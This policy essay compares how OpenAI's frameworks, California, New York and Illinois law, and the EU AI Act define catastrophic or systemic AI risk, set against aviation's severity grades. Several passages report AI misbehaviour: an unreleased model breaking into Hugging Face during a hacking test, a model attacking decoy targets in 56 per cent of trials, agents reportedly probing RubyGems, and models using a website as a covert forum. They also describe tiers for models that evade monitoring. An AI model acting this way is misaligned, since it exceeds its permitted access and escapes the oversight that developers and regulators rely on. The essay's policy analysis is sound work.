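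In a post on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Part of the evidence for the safeguards was a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also relies on filters and monitoring to catch what the model doesn't refuse. An aviation regulator would want to know how the 8.5 per cent that Astra didn't refuse affects the chance of a severe attack, given the other safeguards, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to calculate that.

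The framework also says OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm the release and conclude that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. The reasoning is that a model adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. That may be true, but the exception makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on its least careful competitor. Under the FAA's design rules, engineers must classify a failure the same way even if a rival manufacturer's design is worse.

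### Where other companies set the bar

Anthropic used figures of this size before OpenAI did. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the catastrophes it covered. Anthropic has since revised the policy many times.

xAI set a much lower bar in its August 2025 framework, which singled out misuse that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage through weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. That is closer to the US state laws than to OpenAI.

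The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon described the worst outcome in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind referred to severe harm, Amazon to severe risks to public safety, and Microsoft to threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. Meta described catastrophic outcomes as large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Meta's method comes closest to aviation's because it started with specific outcomes to prevent and worked backwards to the ways a model might contribute to them. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five tests.

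A threshold of thousands of deaths is therefore not an industry standard. Some frameworks give no number, so readers have to infer how much harm the company has in mind from the abilities it treats as dangerous.

### The case for a high bar

OpenAI set its bar high to focus on the gravest risks. It believes only a limited number of abilities could create new risks of severe harm. Tracking each one also takes a lot of work, because staff have to model the threat, test for the ability and design safeguards. The more thorough tests can involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

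The safeguards also use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much as the model use it monitors. It also warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If OpenAI tracked every ability that could contribute to three deaths, it would have to treat ordinary questions about medicines or car repairs like questions about pathogens, and it would probably handle the pathogen questions less carefully as a result.

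Aviation avoids this problem partly because its small events and its disasters often have the same causes. A truck on the runway may cause a near-miss one day and a collision the next, so addressing the causes of near-misses also addresses the causes of collisions. With AI, smaller harms and potential disasters often have different causes. A chatbot's mistake about a painkiller dose is little evidence of whether a model could help design a virus, so it makes sense for different staff to handle the two problems under different rules.

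The high bar is easier to defend because OpenAI has other policies for lesser harms. For example, it bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates attempts to use them for influence operations. These measures mainly catch misuse after release, whereas the framework can block a release. Acting afterwards is often reasonable for harms that people can notice and correct.

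The best argument for treating some harms separately is that they leave no chance to act afterwards. After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and regulators can ground the aircraft type before another one fails. But an engineered pathogen, once released, might kill thousands of people before anyone knew where it came from, so nobody can find the right safeguards against it by trial and error. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in the last of its five tests, which selects harms that are immediate or irreparable.

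But this argument is about whether people can recover from a harm and learn from it, not how many people it kills. A sudden attack that killed two hundred people would be just as irreversible for its victims, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify a minimum in the thousands. Justifying that minimum also requires the argument about limited attention.

Smaller incidents can be warnings of a disaster, even when it would be too late to learn from the disaster itself. In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in of that kind is far below the bar for severe harm, but OpenAI still isolated its training systems more strictly from the internet, extended its monitoring and slowed some of its training. It also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the original one, with tempting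 targets placed nearby to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those targets in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did.

The break-in was evidence about a risk that the Preparedness Framework covers, even though it did too little harm to count. Aviation authorities use near-misses as evidence in much the same way. The framework has no grade for such an event. OpenAI has a separate incident response plan under which staff determine an incident's severity, but its description of the plan doesn't give the grades, so outsiders can't use them to compare incidents.

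### The levels OpenAI removed

The beta version of OpenAI's framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI removed Low and Medium in 2025. thezvi objected that those levels had helped people think about what different models could do, even if nothing happened when a model moved from one to the other.

OpenAI's reason was that the two levels "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. This is mostly right. The beta allowed the company to release a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, and to develop a model further only if it scored High or below. Those rules depended on the lines between Medium and High and between High and Critical, both of which still exist. No such rule depended on the line between Low and Medium.

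The line between Low and Medium was informative, though, because a move across it would have given outsiders an early sign that models were getting closer to High. In cybersecurity, a model counted as Medium in the beta if it made attackers significantly more productive at key tasks, for example by saving them more than half their time. Since 2025, a model that is nearly useless to attackers has had the same status in the framework as one that falls just short of High.

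OpenAI has since brought back part of the scale. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, has three tiers for cyberattacks and for weapons. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical. Tier 1 covers roughly the old Low level and part of Medium. It includes models that add little to what is already public and some that give experts or attackers modest help.

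A more important change in 2025 was in how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release. Under the beta, staff repeated their tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and the result had to be Medium or lower. Now OpenAI can release a model still rated High, or even Critical, if the Safety Advisory Group is confident in the safeguards around it and the leadership agrees. The new rule relies on judgment instead of a required score, and it counts protections outside the model, such as monitoring, which tests of the model alone could miss.

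By late 2026, the lack of lower levels mattered less for OpenAI's strongest models, because few of their ratings would have been Low or Medium. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra was also rated High for self-improvement, and only Sol was rated below High in any category.

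The scale now lacks detail at the top. GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity in September and GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical in November, so the rating can't show whether the later model is more dangerous, or by how much. Aviation's open-ended worst class has the same weakness, but the number of people an aircraft can carry changes much more slowly. Restoring the Low and Medium levels wouldn't solve this, and it wouldn't give OpenAI grades of harm like aviation's, because all four original levels described what a model could do.

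### Whether the figures are too loose to test

"Thousands of people" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and "hundreds of billions of dollars" could mean 200 billion or 900 billion. The definition also doesn't specify what makes an injury grave, over what period to count the harm, or whether the harm must come from a single event.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack 3,000 companies over two years, and each company loses $100 million. Each attack falls far below the bar, but the losses total $300 billion. The definition alone doesn't settle whether this is severe harm. OpenAI's threshold for High in cybersecurity suggests that it might be, because the associated risk includes a much larger volume of existing kinds of attack. The "instantaneous or irremediable" test suggests that it might not be, since companies could improve their defences during those two years.

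The vague threshold matters little when the possible harm is far above it. If a new pathogen could kill millions, it makes no difference whether "thousands" starts at 2,000 or 9,000. The vagueness also doesn't affect OpenAI's tests, which measure abilities. Exact figures would matter mainly for risks close to the threshold, such as the wave of cyberattacks, and for deciding whether a new kind of risk belongs in the framework.

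A greater difficulty comes at the end of the process, when the Safety Advisory Group has to decide whether the risk of severe harm is small enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard for safeguards at High "super vague" and objects that the required level of assurance is unclear. Changing "thousands" to "at least 1,000" would not meet this objection, because the group would still have no stated limit on how likely a thousand deaths may be when it recommends a release.

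## The US state laws' view: fix a lower number in statute

Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The 50-person threshold is well above the few deaths in aviation's worst category and far below the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and the other two states copied most of its definition.

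### California's definition, element by element

The conditions attached to the figures narrow their scope considerably. The text below is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online collection of AI laws.

California's statute gives a number for severity but not for likelihood. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", so a developer has to decide for itself whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is material.

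The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because storage counts, the definition can cover a model stolen before release. The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it needn't be the only or main cause.

The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people would qualify even if nobody died, while one that killed 50 and injured nobody else would not. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value doesn't count. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" is probably broader, because a pandemic can cost a country years of lost output without damaging anyone's property.

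The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

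The weapons clause covers help that a model gives to people, but the cyberattack clause doesn't. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack that destroys $2 billion of property, the loss is large enough, but the attack probably falls outside the definition because a human supervised it. A July 2025 draft would have included the attack, because it covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

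The statute also excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government, from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, and from information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim the last exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them.

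### How the number moved

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no figure | At least $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 and signed that December | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| California SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California SB 53, enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
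| New York RAISE Act, amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

The definition mattered more in SB 1047 than it does in SB 53, because SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but doesn't prohibit a release. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, but he didn't object to how much harm the definition required.

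The legislative analyses of SB 53 give no reason for choosing 50 casualties as the threshold. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) defended the figure of 100 as a "high threshold" that would capture only the most dire situations. The same document lists amendments that cut the figure to 50 among "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", although halving the threshold is a substantive change.

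A second analysis that September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), gives the new figure without explaining it. The committee lists many ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opposition, but the lower casualty figure made it broader. The committee also cites advice from the governor's expert group to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of older technologies such as search engines. That is a reason to cover weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, but not to choose 50 over 100 or 500.

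Without a stated reason for choosing 50, nobody can check whether the number still serves its purpose as models change, though any exact number is partly arbitrary, including the FAA's three deaths. California also left the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the number, out of its regular reviews. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

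Accounts of New York's number disagree because the law changed three months after the governor signed it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm", which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) gives as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and the bill's sponsor then agreed that she would sign the original and legislators would amend it in a second bill. When she signed it in December, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that a substantial rewrite would follow.

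The second bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the article that Hochul had signed with one that uses California's definition, including "more than fifty people". Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Each number is therefore correct for a different date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027, so the difference should have no practical effect.

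Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's figures, causes and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition virtually identical to those of the other two states. The law takes effect in January 2027.

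### The case for a number in law

Before these laws, each company chose its own threshold. xAI's was a hundred deaths and OpenAI's was thousands, while several others gave no figure. OpenAI had also changed "many individuals" to "thousands" in its definition without needing anyone's permission. A statute requires every large developer to address the same harms, and none can raise the threshold by editing a policy.

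People outside the company can also check an event against a numerical threshold afterwards. If an attack kills 70 people, a court or a journalist can compare the death toll with the number in the statute. They couldn't do that with Amazon's phrase "severe risks to public safety", because it contains no number.

The number also clarifies other duties. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. An employee deciding whether to risk their job by reporting a problem is better off with a definition that uses the number 50 than with one that uses the word "severe".

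However, the law does not treat developers entirely alike. Each company sets its own capability thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, so two companies with equally dangerous models could both comply while one takes far more care. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this revenue cutoff, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small firms can build powerful and potentially risky models.

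Enforcement is also limited. A death toll above 50 isn't itself a violation of SB 53. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions to detect violations.

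Independent audits would partly address that criticism. California's legislators planned to require them from 2030 but dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois has since become the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### What counts as one incident

SB 53 doesn't define "incident". The July 2025 draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that that wording contradicted "single incident" and vastly expanded the bill, and legislators had removed the wording by September.

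Suppose an AI model acting without human supervision had carried out the two-year wave of attacks on 3,000 companies described earlier, and the $300 billion in losses was all property. Under the July draft, a court could have treated the attacks as one scheme. Under the enacted text, each $100 million attack looks like a separate incident, far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer could also point to the deleted phrase as evidence that legislators meant to exclude such campaigns. But if the model released a single self-spreading program that reached all 3,000 companies overnight, the same losses would probably count as one incident.

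Unlike California's law, OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so the $300 billion campaign might meet OpenAI's definition but not California's, even though OpenAI's threshold is much higher.

Attacks on people raise the same problem. If a model gives ten strangers expert help with making a nerve agent, and each of them kills six people in a different city, the police would count ten attacks, none of them near the threshold. The Attorney General could argue that the incident was the model's repeated failure to refuse, which led to 60 deaths. The statute gives this argument some support because it describes the incident by what the model does, but most people wouldn't call ten attacks in ten cities a single incident.

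Aviation largely avoids this difficulty because a flight is a natural unit and the threshold is low enough that grouping rarely matters. If a design fault brings down four airliners, each crash is catastrophic by itself, whether investigators count one event or four. With a threshold of 50, the grouping can decide whether the definition applies.

### What counts as a material contribution

SB 53 also doesn't say how large a contribution must be to count as material. New York's original text was stricter. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that that text would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". The amended act contains neither test.

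Suppose a trained chemist kills 80 people with a nerve agent after asking a model for help with one difficult step. Investigators could establish the death toll within days, but to decide whether the model materially contributed, they would have to judge whether, and how soon, the chemist would have solved the problem alone. They would also have to check whether the model's answer was already in a textbook or on a website, because the exclusion for public information would then apply. New York's act also leaves large developers free to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

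Courts often decide how much a product or a person contributed to an injury, so these questions aren't a reason to abandon the number. But they weaken the claim that a fixed number is easy to apply after an event. The questions are even harder to answer before an event, when a developer writing its framework has to answer them for attacks that nobody has carried out.

### OpenAI's two definitions

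OpenAI now uses both the legal threshold and its own much higher one, which remains in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its official framework under California law, covers risks that include a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property losses.

OpenAI's wording is confusing. It uses the term "severe harm" in both documents, but the term can refer to 51 deaths in one and thousands in the other. The newer document also mentions only fatalities, whereas SB 53 counts serious injuries too. This probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

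OpenAI says it "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" in its two frameworks because they have different purposes. The Frontier Governance Framework is meant to meet the baseline requirements of the new laws. The Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond those requirements, and is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks.

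That is a fair reason to have two documents, but it doesn't explain why the company's threshold for severe harm should be so much higher than the law's. The Preparedness Framework may require safeguards beyond the law's, but its definition of severe harm covers fewer events. OpenAI could defend the gap with its older argument that a high threshold keeps attention on the most serious risks, though the new document doesn't repeat it.

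The lower number doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's capability thresholds, since Tiers 2 and 3 for weapons and cyberattacks still follow High and Critical. The legal figure is about 40 times lower than "thousands", even if that means only 2,000, but a model needs essentially the same ability to reach each threshold.

This makes sense for weapons. A novice who can make a nerve agent might kill 60 people or 6,000, depending on how much they make and where they release it, and no test of the model could predict which. Lowering the threshold for harm therefore doesn't always lower the level of ability needed to reach it.

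The same reasoning is less convincing for cyberattacks. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that give material technical help with active attacks using known methods, and one of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. Such a campaign is unlikely to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it could plausibly cost one billion. OpenAI doesn't explain why a model that can help with such a campaign belongs in the lowest tier. California's list of causes may explain this, because it excludes attacks that humans direct, however much they cost.

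The new laws changed which risks OpenAI assesses. The Frontier Governance Framework adds tiers for loss of control and describes that risk using the list in California's SB 53: murder, assault, extortion and theft. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when staff monitor its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, which isn't among the causes listed in SB 53 and comes from the EU's rules.

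OpenAI's commitments are split between two documents, which affects what California can enforce. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law. But the Preparedness Framework contains the promise to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI broke that promise, the Attorney General probably couldn't seek a penalty for that alone.

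## The EU's view: describe systemic risk without a number

The EU AI Act sets no number of deaths or sum of money at which a risk becomes systemic. It describes the kind of risk it covers, and providers, the companies that put the most capable models on the market, have to judge which risks fit that description. Most of the guidance on how to judge is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months, with comments from providers and civil society. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so.

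### The definition, part by part

Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes systemic risk in one four-part sentence.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's cutoff. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find other tests.

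The word "specific" excludes many risks. Suppose many employers use hiring software that runs on a general-purpose model and ranks applicants with foreign surnames lower. The discrimination could affect millions of people. But if much weaker models have the same bias, the risk probably isn't specific to the most advanced ones, and preventing it is left to other EU rules.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the "Union market". This condition is odd for a safety rule and probably reflects the EU's legal power to regulate its single market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from their actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to certain interests. Under a literal reading, reach alone is enough, though every risk the Code names also involves a harm.

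Under the EU AI Act, systemic risks can affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of false content. The Act doesn't rank these interests, so harm to rights can qualify even if no one dies.

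Finally, the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. If dozens of medical software firms build on the same model, a fault in it can reach hundreds of hospitals, which may not know that they all depend on it.

The EU definition separates systemic risks from ordinary ones by their scale and spread, where the other definitions use a count of deaths. Suppose a model becomes persuasive enough to talk some seriously ill people out of treatment. One resulting death wouldn't make the risk systemic. But if the model ran inside health apps with 100 million users, thousands of people could die in separate incidents. The EU definition could cover those deaths, but California's wouldn't, partly because no single incident would kill more than 50 people.

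The wording fits a concentrated attack less well, because a nerve agent released in an underground station might kill 80 people without any harm passing along a value chain. One answer is that the dangerous ability spreads, since everyone with access to the model can get the same help. That argument is unnecessary under the Code, which explicitly lists weapons as a systemic risk.

### Four named risks and a test for others

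Signatories must treat four risks as systemic and assess each of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: making attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions

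These descriptions express severity in words such as "large-scale" and "significantly". A weapons risk doesn't have to threaten any particular number of lives.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start by listing risks to the five protected interests. The examples the Code suggests include privacy, public mental health, the environment, the concentration of power, and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. Signatories then consider the nature and possible causes of each risk.

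A systemic risk must have three characteristics, all from Article 3(65): it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale. Six other characteristics make a risk more likely to be systemic: it grows with a model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, it can materialise quickly, it can set off other risks, its damage is hard to reverse, or a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm. The Code doesn't specify how many of the six a risk needs.

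A slow or reversible harm can therefore qualify, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or beyond repair. None of the nine characteristics specifies a number of victims, but where the list is unclear, signatories must interpret it in light of the harm's probability and severity.

### Estimating severity without a common scale

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as aviation does. Signatories have to estimate both for every systemic risk they identify. Before doing so, they write scenarios in which the harm could occur, gather evidence such as records of past incidents, test the model and work out how the model could lead to the harm.

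Companies may express their estimate of systemic risk in almost any suitable form. The European Commission gives three examples: a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of ratings such as an unlikely event with a high impact, or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. It doesn't define the words or give figures for the ranges, so one company could call a risk "critical" that another calls "moderate". The only numerical example expresses severity in money, which is a poor measure of harms such as election manipulation.

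The Commission did set a common scale for aviation, where an assessor can count the seats on an aircraft, but nobody can make a comparable count for an AI model that millions of people use for different purposes.

### What a risk tier must contain

A risk tier is a level that a provider defines in advance and then compares with its model. For each of the four named risks, the Code sets three requirements:

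- The provider defines its tiers in terms of what a model can do. It may add the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), estimates of risk or other suitable measures.
- The tiers are measurable.
- At least one tier is above anything the model has reached.

For any other systemic risk, a provider may choose a different kind of acceptance criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

The provider must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve after testing, and people may bypass the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider can't go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

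The Code sets no common level for any tier. Suppose one company requires extra safeguards before releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a known nerve agent, while a second requires them only once a model can help an expert design a new one. Both thresholds describe measurable capabilities, and both companies can define a higher tier that their models have not reached. The second company could therefore meet the three requirements and still release, without those safeguards, a model that the first would hold back.

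The first requirement also makes it hard to define a tier by its outcome. For the four named risks, "could kill 1,000 people" wouldn't be enough alone, because it doesn't describe an ability. A company could add such an estimate to a description of capability, but OpenAI hasn't done so in its tiers for weapons and cyberattacks. The 50-death figure in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework helps define which risks the document covers, but no tier uses it as a threshold. xAI's 2025 figure of a hundred deaths likewise described the misuse its framework addressed.

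The third requirement partly addresses the open-ended top class. When a model reaches a provider's highest tier, the provider has to write another. If Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity means that it has also reached OpenAI's Tier 3, OpenAI would have to write a fourth tier. The new tier would distinguish between more and less capable models, but not between attacks that cost one billion dollars and attacks that cost a hundred billion.

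Providers must also estimate in their frameworks when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. Airlines have no reason to make a similar forecast about when their aircraft will become capable of a worse kind of crash.

### Serious incidents

The Act sets a much lower bar for harm that has already happened. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

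The Code gives signatories a deadline for reporting such incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

| What the model led to | First report due within | Named in the Act's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model itself | 5 days | No |
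| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

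The deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm. A company has ten days to report a death, five to report a serious hack, and two to report a crippled power grid. A likely reason is that an attack on a grid may still be spreading, so a quick warning could limit the damage. The number of victims doesn't affect the deadline either, so a company would have ten days to report one death or a thousand. The first report does have to be more detailed for a more severe incident.

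EU law nevertheless grades incidents more finely than risks. Every signatory must sort incidents into the same four groups, but a risk is either systemic or not, and each provider defines any further grades itself.

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 showed that this approach can catch an event that a casualty threshold would miss. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that California's officials considered the incident below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU. The EU's list of incidents, rather than its definition of systemic risk, covered the break-in. GovAI also points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, which is routine after a plane crash.

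The Act's definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, so a company that relies on the Act alone would have to decide whether a hack had seriously harmed property or caused one of the other listed harms. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

In an earlier case, reported in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers disclosed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said they had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. It hadn't filed an incident report on this, or on an episode in which its models used a German-language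 website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how grave an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

If the researchers are right and the attempt failed, the RubyGems episode looks like a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories have to consider near misses when they identify risks, and review their frameworks if a near miss suggests that a risk is no longer acceptable. They have to report serious incidents but don't have to report near misses separately, so the AI Office might learn of a series of near misses only after a later event causes serious harm.

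### The case for leaving out the number

The best reason to define systemic risk without a number is that some grave harms kill no one. Suppose a government uses an advanced model to hold private conversations with ten million voters before a close foreign election, finding out what each one fears and telling them different lies. This changes the result, but nobody dies and no property is lost. California's definition doesn't cover this case, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The EU's rules require providers to assess the risk because harmful manipulation is one of the four named risks.

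If lawmakers defined such a harm by the number of voters who changed their minds, nobody could measure it reliably. The damage to an election also depends on how close it was. A threshold of 100,000 voters would be far too high in one country and might be too low in another.

Unlike California's definition, the EU's does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so it avoids the difficulty of deciding what counts as one. The two-year campaign against 3,000 companies and the ten nerve-agent attacks in different cities would both clearly be harm at scale.

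A description can also stay current as models gain new abilities. What counts as "most advanced" changes with the technology, without a vote in parliament, and the Commission can revise the Code more easily than lawmakers can amend the Act. The drafters recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. California, by contrast, left its figure of 50 people out of its regular reviews.

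But a standard that moves with the most advanced models can stop covering a danger once other models pose it too, a weakness that a fixed number of deaths wouldn't have. Suppose that in 2026 only the best models can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and by 2029 dozens of mid-ranking models can do it too. A provider of one of those models could argue that the risk was no longer specific to the most advanced systems, even though the nerve agent would be just as deadly. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft already follow similar reasoning. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. That makes sense for theft, because a thief could download a better model for free, but it also means that a model can become exempt because the danger has spread.

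### Who draws the line

The main objection is that providers choose their own tiers. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to set a threshold just above the level its next model will reach, and without a common standard, an outsider can't easily show that the threshold is wrong.

The Code of Practice requires providers to justify their choices to the AI Office. A provider must explain in its framework why its risk tiers keep the risk acceptable, and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It must also send a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report must give a detailed case for accepting the risk, the size of the safety margin and the conditions under which the case would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include random samples from the tests so that officials can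 check the provider's interpretation of them. The Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days, but the provider must still submit an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

This is a stronger check than a company's promise to follow its own policy. An official who reads several frameworks side by side can see that one company's line is much looser than the others and ask why. The Code also requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond the practices that providers generally accept, so a company whose tiers were well behind its competitors' would struggle to comply. If all the companies were lax, comparing them wouldn't reveal it, and the official would have to rely on outside research.

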